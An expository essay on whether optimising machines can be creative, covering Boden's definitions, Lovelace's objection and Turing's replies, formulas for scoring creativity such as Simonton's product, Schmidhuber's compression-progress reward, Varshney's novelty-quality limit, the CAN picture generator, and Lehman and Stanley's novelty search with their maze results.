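# Machine creativity as goal-directed optimisation

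## What does it mean to ask whether an optimising machine is creative?

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to write, compose, design and discover. Boden (2009), a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, notes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth Summer School, which people often treat as the start of AI, named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. She also remarks that many otherwise hard-headed scientists doubt that a computer could ever be creative. One reason for the doubt is that engineers make today's language models and image generators by optimisation, which means repeatedly changing a candidate or a model so that it scores better on some measure. On this view, a machine made this way can only be a device for getting a high score. Whether the view is right depends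 on what creativity is and how the score relates to anyone's goals.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly work with the standard definition, on which a creative product is both original and effective. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes it as relatively consensual, and Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that the article setting it out is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. The definition excludes a page of random letters, which is almost certainly original but useless, and a correct multiplication table, which is useful but not original. An effective product need not be morally good. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, a survey of the field, repeat the philosopher Berys Gaut's point that a person can be creative in designing instruments of torture.

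In her book *The Creative Mind*, Boden requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable, whereas her 2009 article requires only novelty and value. Ismayilzada and colleagues compare the three-part definition to the United States Patent Office's rule that an invention must be new, useful and non-obvious.

Boden calls an idea personally creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if it is new to the world. BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the original experimenters' data. These laws were new to the program but already known to physicists. Critics still complained that the programmers had done the hardest part. They had primed BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether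 mathematics describes nature at all.

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory creativity** works within the rules of an existing style or theory to find out what they allow. Mozart spent most of his time doing this.
- **Transformational creativity** changes one of the rules, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and the whole of aromatic chemistry followed.

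Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurry. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade, so somebody has to judge whether the change was deep.

Somebody has to judge value as well. Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and judgements of his work changed only later. Boden concludes that identifying creativity can never be a purely scientific matter, since value depends on social standards, and those for art and fashion shift. This complicates building a creative machine. She says a computer can easily produce new combinations indefinitely, but it is difficult to generate and prune them so that most of what remains is worth having. Optimisation is a way of automating the pruning.

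### A program that improves a melody

There are 13⁸, or about 816 million, eight-note melodies that use only the thirteen notes from one C up to the next. A program starts with one of these melodies, chosen at random. On each round it replaces one note with another at random, passes the new melody to a scorer, and keeps the change unless the score has dropped. Suppose the scorer is a simple rule that gives one point for each of the seven pairs of neighbouring notes if the two are no more than two semitones apart, and three more points if the melody ends on the lower C, its home note. The maximum score is ten, which the program will reach with enough rounds.

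The loop of altering, scoring and keeping is the optimisation. The score is the objective, the quantity that the process increases (in other set-ups the process decreases it, and engineers call it a loss). But the programmer presumably wanted a good tune, and smooth steps with a settled ending are only a rough sign of one. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. This one is very rough, since a little over 22,000 of the possible melodies score ten out of ten, including the home note played eight times in a row.

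The programmer could replace the rule with a person. Karl Sims did something like this in 1991 with a graphics program that displays twelve images at a time. A human viewer picks one or two, and the program mutates and recombines the code behind them to make the next twelve. Boden explains that Sims used no automatic scorer because he did not know which visual properties to favour. The programmer could also collect listeners' ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score the tunes. Either change might improve the tunes, but the score would still be a proxy, because one listener's rating on one afternoon is only a stand-in for the tune being good.

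### Three things called "the goal"

The goal of such a program can mean what the designer wants (here, a good tune), the objective (the score out of ten), or an aim of the finished system, something it steers towards when it runs. The melody program's end product is eight notes, which can't have an aim of this last kind. A trained chess program or software agent, however, keeps choosing actions after training has stopped, so one can reasonably ask what those choices tend to bring about.

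The objective can differ from what the designer wants in ways nobody foresees. Boden describes a team at Sussex that used an evolutionary algorithm, which is similar to the melody loop but works on a whole population of candidates, to evolve oscillator circuits in real hardware. The winning circuit was a primitive radio receiver that picked up a background signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. The result depended on the order in which the team had set some switches, and even on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. The team had wanted an oscillator, but the selection process evidently favoured any circuit whose output resembled an oscillator's.

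The gap between the objective and the system's own aim is harder to see. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came close to it when he discussed teaching a machine by reward and punishment. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely, with no assumption that the machine feels anything. Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought that there are probably very many satisfactory solutions, and that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside the pupil. It seems to follow that a teacher can know precisely what she rewarded and still not know what, if anything, the trained machine is aiming for, because different inner arrangements could earn the same rewards.

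If the complaint that a machine "only optimises" means that it merely carries out its designer's wishes, the radio is a counterexample. AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed from the late 1960s, is arguably another. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and Boden reports that he admitted he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes.

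If the complaint is about the objective, it means that the program kept each result because of its score. This is true by construction, but the results can still be superb. Biological evolution also works by selection, and Boden calls it hugely creative. The complaint has more force when it is about who deserves credit. The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann grants that it feels magical when an optimised animation produces delightful behaviour of its own. But in *What is Creativity?* (2023), he prefers to call such surprises unintended consequences of how somebody designed the objective or its constraints.

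The complaint can also mean that the finished system has one fixed aim and no means of revising it. That would be a serious limitation if true. Hertzmann considers redefining the goal a large part of creative work. He sets out to paint in one style and ends up with another kind of painting, or intends to solve one research problem and publishes on a different one. Finding out whether a given machine can do anything comparable requires examining the machine itself, not just the objective in its training code.

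### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

A version of the complaint predates electronic computers by a century. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built, and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine might compose elaborate music "of any degree of complexity or extent" if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form suited to its operations. But in Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. So she accepted that the engine might compose music, but denied that the music would originate with it.

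Turing answered Lovelace's objection in several ways, some better than others. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines of her day, which gave her no evidence that they could learn. That did not show that no machine could learn. In reply to the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. This is a fair challenge, but it casts doubt on human originality without giving any reason to think a machine can be original.

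Turing's best-known answer addresses the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Because it doesn't, working them out can be valuable. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act on his part and reflected no credit on the machine. He responded that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

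Surprise is a weak defence of creative machines, because it measures what the observer failed to foresee. Hertzmann gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, where a single equation produces a seemingly endless stream of intricate imagery that nobody, including Mandelbrot, could have predicted from the mathematics, yet few people would call the equation creative.

Turing made a better argument in his discussion of learning. Lovelace's phrase was "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If a machine learns its behaviour from a teacher who does not know what is going on inside it, then the teacher does not know how to order that behaviour in any ordinary sense. The teacher has supplied a starting point and a stream of rewards. Boden similarly grants that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but denies that the programmer has therefore told it what to do. These arguments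 remove the easiest reason for saying that the programmer must have originated the behaviour, though they do not prove that the machine originates anything. Researchers later named tests of machine creativity after Lovelace.

### Simulated diamonds and synthetic ones

People who accept all this may still feel that a machine's creativity would not be genuine. An analogy that the philosopher John Haugeland used in the 1980s, when writing about intelligence, helps to clarify this feeling. A simulated diamond is a fake made of some other material, such as glass, that looks like diamond. A synthetic diamond is also artificial, since it is made in a factory, but it is real diamond because it has the same carbon structure as a mined stone.

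A diamond made in a laboratory is still a real diamond. Similarly, a machine's creativity isn't false simply because people made the machine. Someone making a better argument against it would need to show that the machine lacks a property creativity requires. Chemists know which property makes something a diamond and can test for it, but there is no agreement on which property makes something creative. If creativity only requires producing original and effective things, then a machine that produces them is creative. If it requires a certain kind of process, or a mind that means what it does, a machine could match every human product without being creative.

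For some things, history determines whether they are genuine. A perfect copy of a banknote is still counterfeit because the issuing bank didn't authorise it. Anyone who thinks creativity also depends on history, and not only on the qualities of the finished work, will care where a poem came from even when no reader could tell the difference.

### Creative outputs and creative systems

David Cope's program Emmy composed music in the styles of Bach, Beethoven, Chopin and others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that traditional AI techniques could not produce music of human quality, but according to Boden he changed his mind after playing through some of Emmy's new "Chopin" mazurkas. Other people dismissed the pieces because a computer had written them, and some refused to listen at all. Better music could not have answered their objection, because they objected to its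 source. In 2005, partly because of these reactions, Cope destroyed the musical database he had spent 25 years building.

Whether a system's outputs are creative is a separate question from whether the system is creative, but researchers often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. Hertzmann criticises studies that infer that an algorithm is creative because people rate its products highly. He imagines an employee who knows no Spanish but produces a Spanish poem by following complicated rules exactly, perhaps rolling dice along the way. Readers find the poem original and wonderful, but he thinks most people would not call the employee creative. The example is persuasive about the employee, but the employee corresponds to the processor, and people who call a program creative do not usually mean that the processor is. The example leaves open whether the rules, or the rules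 and the employee together, are creative.

Ismayilzada and colleagues cite an example from Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds that are valuable and sometimes original in form, but hardly anyone would call the crust creative. Gaut's explanation is that the crust lacks agency. Philosophers have developed this idea into the intentional agency condition, which says that nothing is creative unless it results from an agent's intentional action. Conversely, a researcher may work on a problem with great inventiveness for years and produce nothing of value.

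For some purposes only the outputs matter. A company that wants new drug molecules does not need to know whether its software is creative, as long as the molecules are new and they work. But Hertzmann is probably right that most people who ask whether a computer can be creative want to know whether it resembles a creative person. Boden thought the answer depended on disputes about meaning, consciousness, and whether a computer could ever belong to the human moral community, and she told even her youngest readers not to expect a resolution in their lifetimes. Listeners could rate the eight-note melody from a recording without knowing what had written it, but to rate the program they would have to look at how it worked and agree on which of its workings matter.

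## How can creativity be written down as an objective?

To optimise a program for creativity, an engineer has to express creativity as a number. The eight-note melody program used a score out of ten, and a program for finding creative melodies would need a creativity score instead. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one, and the choice matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same ideas completely differently.

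### Novelty multiplied by usefulness

The standard definition suggests an obvious recipe: rate an idea for originality, rate it for effectiveness, and combine the two ratings. The psychologist Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argued for multiplying them. If researchers added the ratings, somebody who invented the wheel today would count as extremely creative because wheels are so useful. So would somebody who designed an airplane made of cinderblocks, because the design is so original. Simonton's formula is

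C = N × U × S

where C is creativity, N is novelty, U is usefulness and S is surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A zero for any of the three makes the whole product zero, which disposes of both the wheel and the airplane.

Leaving surprise aside for a moment, consider five ideas for keeping the saddle of a parked bicycle dry, with made-up scores:

| Idea | Novelty | Usefulness | Product | Average |
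|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie a plastic bag over the saddle | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| Fit a cover that rolls out of the seat post | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.413 | 0.650 |
| Build a saddle that flips upside down | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Heat the saddle until the rain boils off | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.675 |
| Carve the saddle from bath sponge | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

With the same ratings, any of the five ideas can be the most creative, depending on the rule. Multiplying novelty by usefulness puts the roll-out cover first, while a plain average puts the heated saddle first. A company that discards every idea scoring below 0.5 for usefulness and takes the most novel of the rest gets the flipping saddle. Weighted averages can put the ideas at the top or bottom of the table first. The plastic bag wins with 0.77 when usefulness has 80% of the weight, and the sponge wins with 0.90,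 just ahead of the heated saddle, when novelty has 90%.

The Patent Office applies its criteria as thresholds because it has to either grant or refuse a patent. Thresholds suit that decision but work badly for an optimiser. If the melody program's scorer returned only "pass" or "fail", the program would search at random until a melody passed, and the score could not guide any further improvement.

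Multiplication also has a practical advantage over addition. If one laboratory scores novelty from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, ranking ideas by the product gives both the same order, while ranking by the sum may not. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) uses the geometric mean (for two ratings, the square root of their product) partly for this reason, and compares each idea with the best competitor already known. But multiplication only makes sense if zero means none, as Simonton points out. Researchers often ask people for ratings from 1 to 5. On that scale, a worthless idea of maximum novelty scores 5 × 1 = 5 and beats an idea rated 2 for both novelty and value, which scores 2 × 2 = 4.

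Simonton added surprise because he thought some ideas could be equally novel and useful but differ in creativity. In his best example, the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special theory of relativity both explain why the Michelson-Morley experiment found nothing, and their equations are equivalent, so he counts them as equally novel and useful. He scores relativity higher on surprise because Einstein discarded some central premises of classical physics, whereas the contraction was a patch on it. He takes his standard for surprise from patent law, where an invention must not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. The same output could therefore score zero with an expert judge and quite well with a beginner.

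Researchers now measure the creativity of language models by multiplying novelty by quality. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) averages this product over a benchmark, so the same gain in quality raises the score more on unusual inputs than on familiar ones.

All these formulas still need the designer to supply the ratings, which is the hard part. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a common method for rating novelty in text, in which a program turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from other texts. They consider value the hardest part to evaluate, since it might mean beauty in painting and logical correctness in science. Bhattacharjya, Subramanian and Varshney (2018), in *Generalization across Contexts in Unsupervised Computational Creativity*, note that engineers typically either write the quality function by hand from domain knowledge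 or train it on labelled examples. A reward model is a quality function trained to predict human judgements.

Because judgements of value shift, some theorists would drop value from the definition. They also argue, according to Ismayilzada and colleagues, that in visual art novelty can itself be the value. This is a reasonable objection to a definition, since a historian can wait a century to see how a painting fares, but an optimiser needs a score during the search. A score for novelty alone would favour the sponge saddle. Novelty search, a method that rewards only being different from earlier finds, gets useful results in some settings, but someone still has to recognise which results are useful.

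### Rewarding a learner for compressing better

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed a reward that needs no rating of usefulness at all. A computer scientist, he starts from the observation that understanding something allows you to describe it more briefly. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, and anyone who has it can record the paths of falling apples in far less space than a list of positions would take up. Schmidhuber would reward a learning program each time it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed so far. The reward is

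r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the learner's whole history of observations, p_old is the program it used to reproduce that history before learning, p_new is the program it uses afterwards, and C is the length of the description in bits. So r is the number of bits the learner has saved. Both programs have to describe the same history, including the latest observations. Otherwise the learner would seem to lose ground whenever it saw anything at all, simply because there was more to describe.

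Suppose that a learner has observed the sixteen bits 0110011001100110. At first it can only store them behind the instruction "print the following", which takes up 2 bits, so the description is 18 bits long. Then it finds that the string is 0110 four times over. The instruction "print the following four times" takes up 4 bits and the block 0110 takes up another 4, which makes 8. The learner earns 18 − 8 = 10. (The lengths of the instructions are invented, but a real scheme has to count them somehow, or a learner could hide its whole history inside one free instruction.)

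The learner earns no reward for going over the same string again, because the description stays at 8 bits. It also earns no reward from sixteen coin flips such as 1101000101110100, because it cannot shorten their description, which stays at 18 bits. Schmidhuber's own examples are an agent sitting in the dark, which can soon predict its visual input completely, and an agent facing a screen of white noise, which can never predict its input. Neither agent makes any progress, and he calls both kinds of data boring.

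In his 1990 system, the reward was the size of the prediction error, because he assumed that a learner with large errors would improve. But a program with that reward can watch white noise for ever, collecting reward for errors it can never reduce. He corrected this in 1991 by rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) explains the underlying problem using two classical measures of information. Shannon entropy treats pure noise as maximally informative, while Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, assumes an observer with an unlimited ability to find hidden structure. Neither measure accounts for what a particular observer can learn.

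The same data can be noise to one learner and a discovery to another, as the digits of π show. A learner that predicts each digit from statistics on the last few will do no better than guessing, so it makes no progress. But a short program computes all the digits, and a learner that can search through programs might find it and earn an enormous reward. Schmidhuber explains taste in music the same way. You learn nothing more from a song you have just heard ten times in a row. Schönberg's twelve-tone music is too irregular for many listeners, but those who have studied its principles can find it rewarding.

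This kind of reward is called intrinsic motivation: the system computes it from its own learning, not from success at an outside task. It can be added to an external reward for reaching a goal or avoiding a wall. A programmer still chose the reward, and whether it amounts to a goal of the system's own is disputed.

Schmidhuber says that his framework specifies the objective of a curious or creative system, but not how to achieve it. The designer has to choose the compressor, the method by which it improves, and the algorithm that turns rewards into actions. These choices largely determine what counts as interesting to the system. One way of choosing actions is theoretically optimal, but no computer can carry it out in finite time.

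An obvious weakness of the theory as an account of creativity is that it rewards learning even when nobody has created anything. A listener who hears a Chopin mazurka for the first time might make as much compression progress as Chopin did, and BACON would have earned a large reward for rediscovering Kepler's third law centuries after Kepler. The learning need not be useful either, since a learner could earn a large reward by working out how an office numbers its furniture. Schmidhuber accepts the point about the listener, and writes that the boundary between artists and their audiences is blurred because both choose actions that expose new regularities. He also assumes that better explanations of the past help to predict the future and so speed up work on external tasks. This is often true, but compression progress is still a measure of curiosity, and at best of what Boden calls personal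 creativity. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) add usefulness by imagining people who judge how useful an idea is before and after trying it, and they measure learning by how much the judgement changes.

The evidence is also uneven. Schmidhuber cites his own experiments in which intrinsic reward sped up the collection of external reward. He also cites 2005 work by Itti and Baldi in which a related measure predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. His case for art and jokes rests on anecdotes, including noticing himself grin while learning to juggle, and on two drawings he made from simple geometric rules.

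### Searching through the rules

A score for novelty or compression progress gives little information about how a system finds its candidates. In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins restated Boden's account of creativity as a search and distinguished three sets of rules. R determines which candidates are allowed, T determines how the search moves from one candidate to the next, and E determines how good a candidate is.

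In the melody program, R allows any eight notes from the thirteen available, T replaces one note at random, and E is the score out of ten. Separating R from T is useful because R can allow a candidate that T cannot reach. If T only swapped neighbouring notes, the program could never add a note that its first melody lacked, although R permits millions of melodies containing that note. A critic who found the output dull could then blame T rather than R, the rules of the style.

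Wiggins treats transformational creativity as the same kind of search one level up, where the candidates are sets of rules. A program would change R or T, run the ordinary search under the new rules, judge the results, and keep or discard the change. This makes the most mysterious of Boden's kinds of creativity seem programmable.

But Boden's problem of telling deep rule changes from trivial ones remains. Adding a fourteenth note to the melody program makes about 660 million new melodies possible, yet the change is musically trivial. Counting new possibilities is therefore not enough, and the program needs a way to score sets of rules. The designer has to supply this along with R, T and E. In this sense, Wiggins provided a vocabulary for describing objectives but did not propose one.

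Searching over rules is formally the same as searching a bigger space that contains all rules and all melodies, so transformation is a form of exploration. The distinction between them still matters in practice because no program can examine more than a tiny part of such a space. A program that can change its rules will look in different places from one that can't, which affects what it is likely to find with limited effort.

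*Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* notes that some programs can already modify their goals during a search, but asks when a system should decide to do so. Wiggins's framework suggests one possible trigger. If T produces something that breaks the rules in R but scores well on E, the program has evidence that R is too narrow. This works only if E can measure the value of something outside those rules. The melody scorer probably couldn't, because it checks only step size and the final note.

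Some philosophers think creativity can't be written down as an objective, because being creative means not following a rule. In *Emerging Ideas*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Fernandez (2025) asks how an algorithm, which consists only of rules, could capture something that requires independence from rules. Fernandez answers that a creative result can depend on the rules and still be emergent, meaning that we can't determine from the rules when it will appear. Fernandez also argues that creative programs often disappoint people because writing out the procedure makes the result less mysterious, and so it feels less creative. This may well be right about how people react, but it also makes creativity depend partly on the observer's ignorance, which was the trouble with Turing's appeal to surprise.

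### The limit on novelty and quality together

Multiplying novelty by quality rewards a system for raising both, but it may not be possible to keep raising both. Lav Varshney looked for the limit in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019). He measured novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new work shifts the overall distribution of works in its domain. One way to write it is

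D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where x runs over the kinds of work in the domain, P(x) is the share of existing works that are of kind x, Q(x) is the share once the new work is included, and Σ means adding up over all kinds.

Suppose a cuisine has 4 recorded dishes and a cook adds one of an entirely new kind. Every old kind's share shrinks to four-fifths of its previous value, so P(x)/Q(x) is 5/4 for each of them and D is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. If the cuisine already has 400 recorded dishes, adding the same dish makes D log₂(401/400), or about 0.004 bits. By this measure, at least, novelty is much harder to achieve in an old field than in a young one. Varshney found that a domain's maturity directly sets the limit on novelty.

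The limit is a curve that gives the highest average novelty any system could achieve at each level of average quality. Varshney compares it to a curve from communications engineering, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given cost. In the bicycle example, a system with no quality requirement could offer the sponge saddle every time, for an average novelty of 1. If the average usefulness has to be at least 0.75, the best possible average novelty is 0.55, and if it has to be 0.95, only the plastic bag is left and novelty drops to 0.05. As expected, the curve slopes down, because a stricter quality requirement leaves fewer options. Varshney's contribution was to work out the curve's form under stated assumptions, including cases where the audience is diverse or the system must estimate quality from samples.

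In *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, Varshney and Varshney (2023) point out that any further constraint, such as requiring the work to be safe or to express an intention, shrinks the available region. They acknowledge that people are often more creative under constraints, but explain that this is a different phenomenon. A poet who has to write a sonnet has fewer poems to choose from, so the best one available can't be any better than before, but she may find a good one sooner because she has less to search. The theorem doesn't include this benefit because it describes an ideal searcher, who gains nothing from a smaller search.

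*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) denies that a writer has to choose between accuracy and originality. It measures the quality of creative choices by the mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where X is the choices, Y is the constraints they answer to, H(X) is how hard the choices are to predict without knowing the constraints, and H(X|Y) is how hard they are to predict once you know them. A good plot twist scores well, because readers don't see it coming but can see afterwards that it had to happen. The paper's computational evidence is thin, as it comes from 20 pairs of texts with a language model's probabilities standing in for the real ones. Still, it makes a fair point about individual works, and it is compatible with Varshney's limit. His curve concerns averages at the very edge of what is possible. A mediocre system is well inside the edge and can improve in novelty and quality at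 the same time.

The theorems concern combinational creativity, and it isn't clear what they imply for someone who changes the rules of the domain, and so changes the trade-off curve. A University of Illinois description of the project says that Varshney was looking for limits on any creative system, "whether human, machine, or hybrid". If the theorems do apply that broadly, the trade-off gives no reason to think machines are less creative than people.

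Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, looked for the trade-off in small language models. They trained the models on a network of invented concepts joined by labelled links, then gave them two concepts and asked for a path from one to the other. A path's novelty was a·h + b·S, where h is the number of links, S is the average rarity of their labels, and a and b are weights the researchers chose. A path was useful only if it connected the two concepts, included every required label and avoided every forbidden one. Its usefulness score rose with the number of labels required or forbidden. The creativity score was novelty times usefulness.

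Novelty fell as the constraints increased in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off might explain why language models produce research ideas that sound novel but prove impractical, and they say it casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of current models. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from this experiment. As they acknowledge, the concepts were synthetic and the largest model was far smaller than today's. Part of the result also follows from the set-up, because each added constraint can only remove permitted paths, no matter who or what is searching for them. Under their formula, a rambling path also counts as more novel than a direct one simply because it is longer.

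### Rewarding pictures that fit no style

Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, built a picture generator around the idea of being novel but not too novel. They took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Berlyne, who argued that people like moderately stimulating things best, and Colin Martindale, who thought artists keep changing their styles because audiences get used to them. (Schmidhuber rejects any fixed ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected, because the right amount depends on what the observer already knows.)

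CAN stands for creative adversarial network. It is a variant of the generative adversarial network, in which engineers train two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real paintings from generated images. The generator turns random numbers into images, and training adjusts it to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Elgammal and colleagues argued that such a system can only ever imitate, since a perfect generator would produce images just like existing art. So they also trained the discriminator to recognise 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art, using 75,753 labelled paintings. The generator's training then reduced this quantity:

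log(1 − A) − Σ [(1/K) log sₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − sₖ)]

Here A is the probability the discriminator assigns to the image being real art, K is the number of styles, sₖ is the probability it assigns to style k, and Σ sums over the styles. The first part falls as the image looks more like art. The rest is lowest when every style is equally likely, which with 25 styles means 4% each. If there were only two styles, the penalty from this second part would be 1.39 for an image the discriminator split 50–50 between them and 4.62 for one it put at 99% in a single style.

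To test the results, the researchers showed images to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether an artist or a computer had made each one. They asked this straight away in one experiment, and in another only after five questions about how likeable, novel, surprising, ambiguous and complex the image was. The share of "artist" answers was as follows:

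| Images | Asked first | Asked last |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| Paintings from the Art Basel 2016 fair | 41% | 48% |

Viewers credited CAN's images to an artist more often than they did paintings from a leading art fair. But the experiment that asked this question first had only 18 participants, and the figure for the same CAN images rose by 22 percentage points when the question came last, so it can hardly be a stable property of the pictures. To avoid revealing which paintings were human work, the researchers had also left out art-fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, the features that would have identified them. As the researchers admit, a system that copied human art perfectly would do even better on this question.

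In another experiment, 21 people rated from 1 to 5 how intentional the pictures looked. CAN's pictures averaged 3.3, against 2.8 for the Abstract Expressionists' and 2.5 for those from the art fair, the opposite of what Elgammal and colleagues had predicted. They leave open whether the differences are statistically significant. If the ratings are meaningful, they suggest that people are not very good at detecting intentions in abstract pictures.

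The most informative experiment compared CAN with a version that had learned the same styles but had no reward for ambiguity. That version produced hazy portraits and landscapes, while CAN's pictures were mostly abstract. Art history students compared pairs of pictures, one from each version, and chose CAN's as more novel 59% of the time and as more attractive 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The reward for ambiguity therefore seems to have had a modest effect on how novel and attractive the students found the pictures.

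Even so, an image that confuses a style classifier isn't necessarily the start of a new style. The discriminator might give 4% to each of the 25 styles because an image belongs to none of them or because it is a muddle of all of them, and the score would be the same. Elgammal and colleagues concede that their system does not model subject matter. They reply that the requirement to look like art keeps the generator from producing arbitrary muddles, and that the system could keep learning from new art. People would still have to supply the new style labels. If critics decided that CAN's pictures were a twenty-sixth style, retraining with that label would push the generator to stop making them.

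## Does aiming at a goal get in the way of creative results?

The melody program discards any change that lowers its score. This is sensible if a poor melody can become a good one without ever getting worse on the way. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Stanley and Lehman argue that ambitious goals can hardly ever be reached through such steady improvement. Their book starts from experiments in which programs did better at a task when nobody rewarded them for progress on it.

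### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman treat achievement as a kind of search, so painting a masterpiece means finding it among all possible images. Measuring progress towards a goal may be fine for improving a golf swing, but it helps less when the goal is distant, because the discoveries that lead there, which they call stepping stones, seldom resemble it. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of somebody setting out to build a computer a thousand years ago, who would probably not have begun with vacuum tubes, even though they were an important step towards the first computer.

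Sometimes a stepping stone looks like a failure. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) describes the case of Spencer Silver, whose task at 3M was to glue aeroplanes together. In 1968 he made an adhesive that peeled off easily, and at first nobody was sure what to do with it. Arthur Fry used it for a sticky bookmark in 1973, and 3M launched Post-it Notes in 1980.

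Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if following the objective is unlikely to lead to what you want. Their simplest example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you have to push them together, which seems to trap them more. A program rewarded for moving the fingers apart would keep pulling. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps you choose a direction.

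People have also reached ambitious goals on purpose, such as landing on the Moon, so a list of accidental discoveries proves little. Experiments are better evidence because researchers can run the same search with and without a reward for progress toward the goal.

### Rewarding whatever is different

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is novelty search. It works like any other evolutionary algorithm, except that the score measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour:

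1. Run each candidate and record a short description of what it did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it stopped.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates, and average the distances to the k nearest.
3. If the average is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive, so that later candidates earn little for doing the same thing.
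4. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest averages.
5. Stop if a candidate happens to have solved the task.

The score in the second step is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and Σ adds up the distances to the k nearest neighbours. The designer chooses k and the distance measure, dist.

Suppose k is 2, dist is the square of the straight-line distance, and earlier robots stopped at (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1). A robot that stops at (2,2) is at distance 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (6,3) has its nearest neighbours at distances 20 and 26, so it scores 23. If the exit is at (1,8), the first robot is closer to it, and a program that rewarded closeness would breed from that one. Novelty search doesn't use the exit's position and breeds from the second robot,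 which has the higher score.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty doesn't have to try everything, because vast numbers of different control programs produce the same behaviour and the task itself limits which behaviours are possible. A two-legged robot rewarded for novelty will first fall over in various ways. Once it has used up the easy ways of falling, it can only do something new by staying on its feet for longer.

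They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. An algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, evolved the networks. One version rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, another rewarded novelty of stopping position, and a third handed out rewards at random. Both mazes had dead ends leading towards the goal, and in the hard one a robot had to go a long way in apparently the wrong direction first. The number of successful runs was as follows:

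| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search, an average of 56,334 against 18,274. Novelty search also did better at producing robots that could walk as far as possible on two legs in 15 simulated seconds. Its walkers averaged 4.04 metres over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for walkers rewarded for distance.

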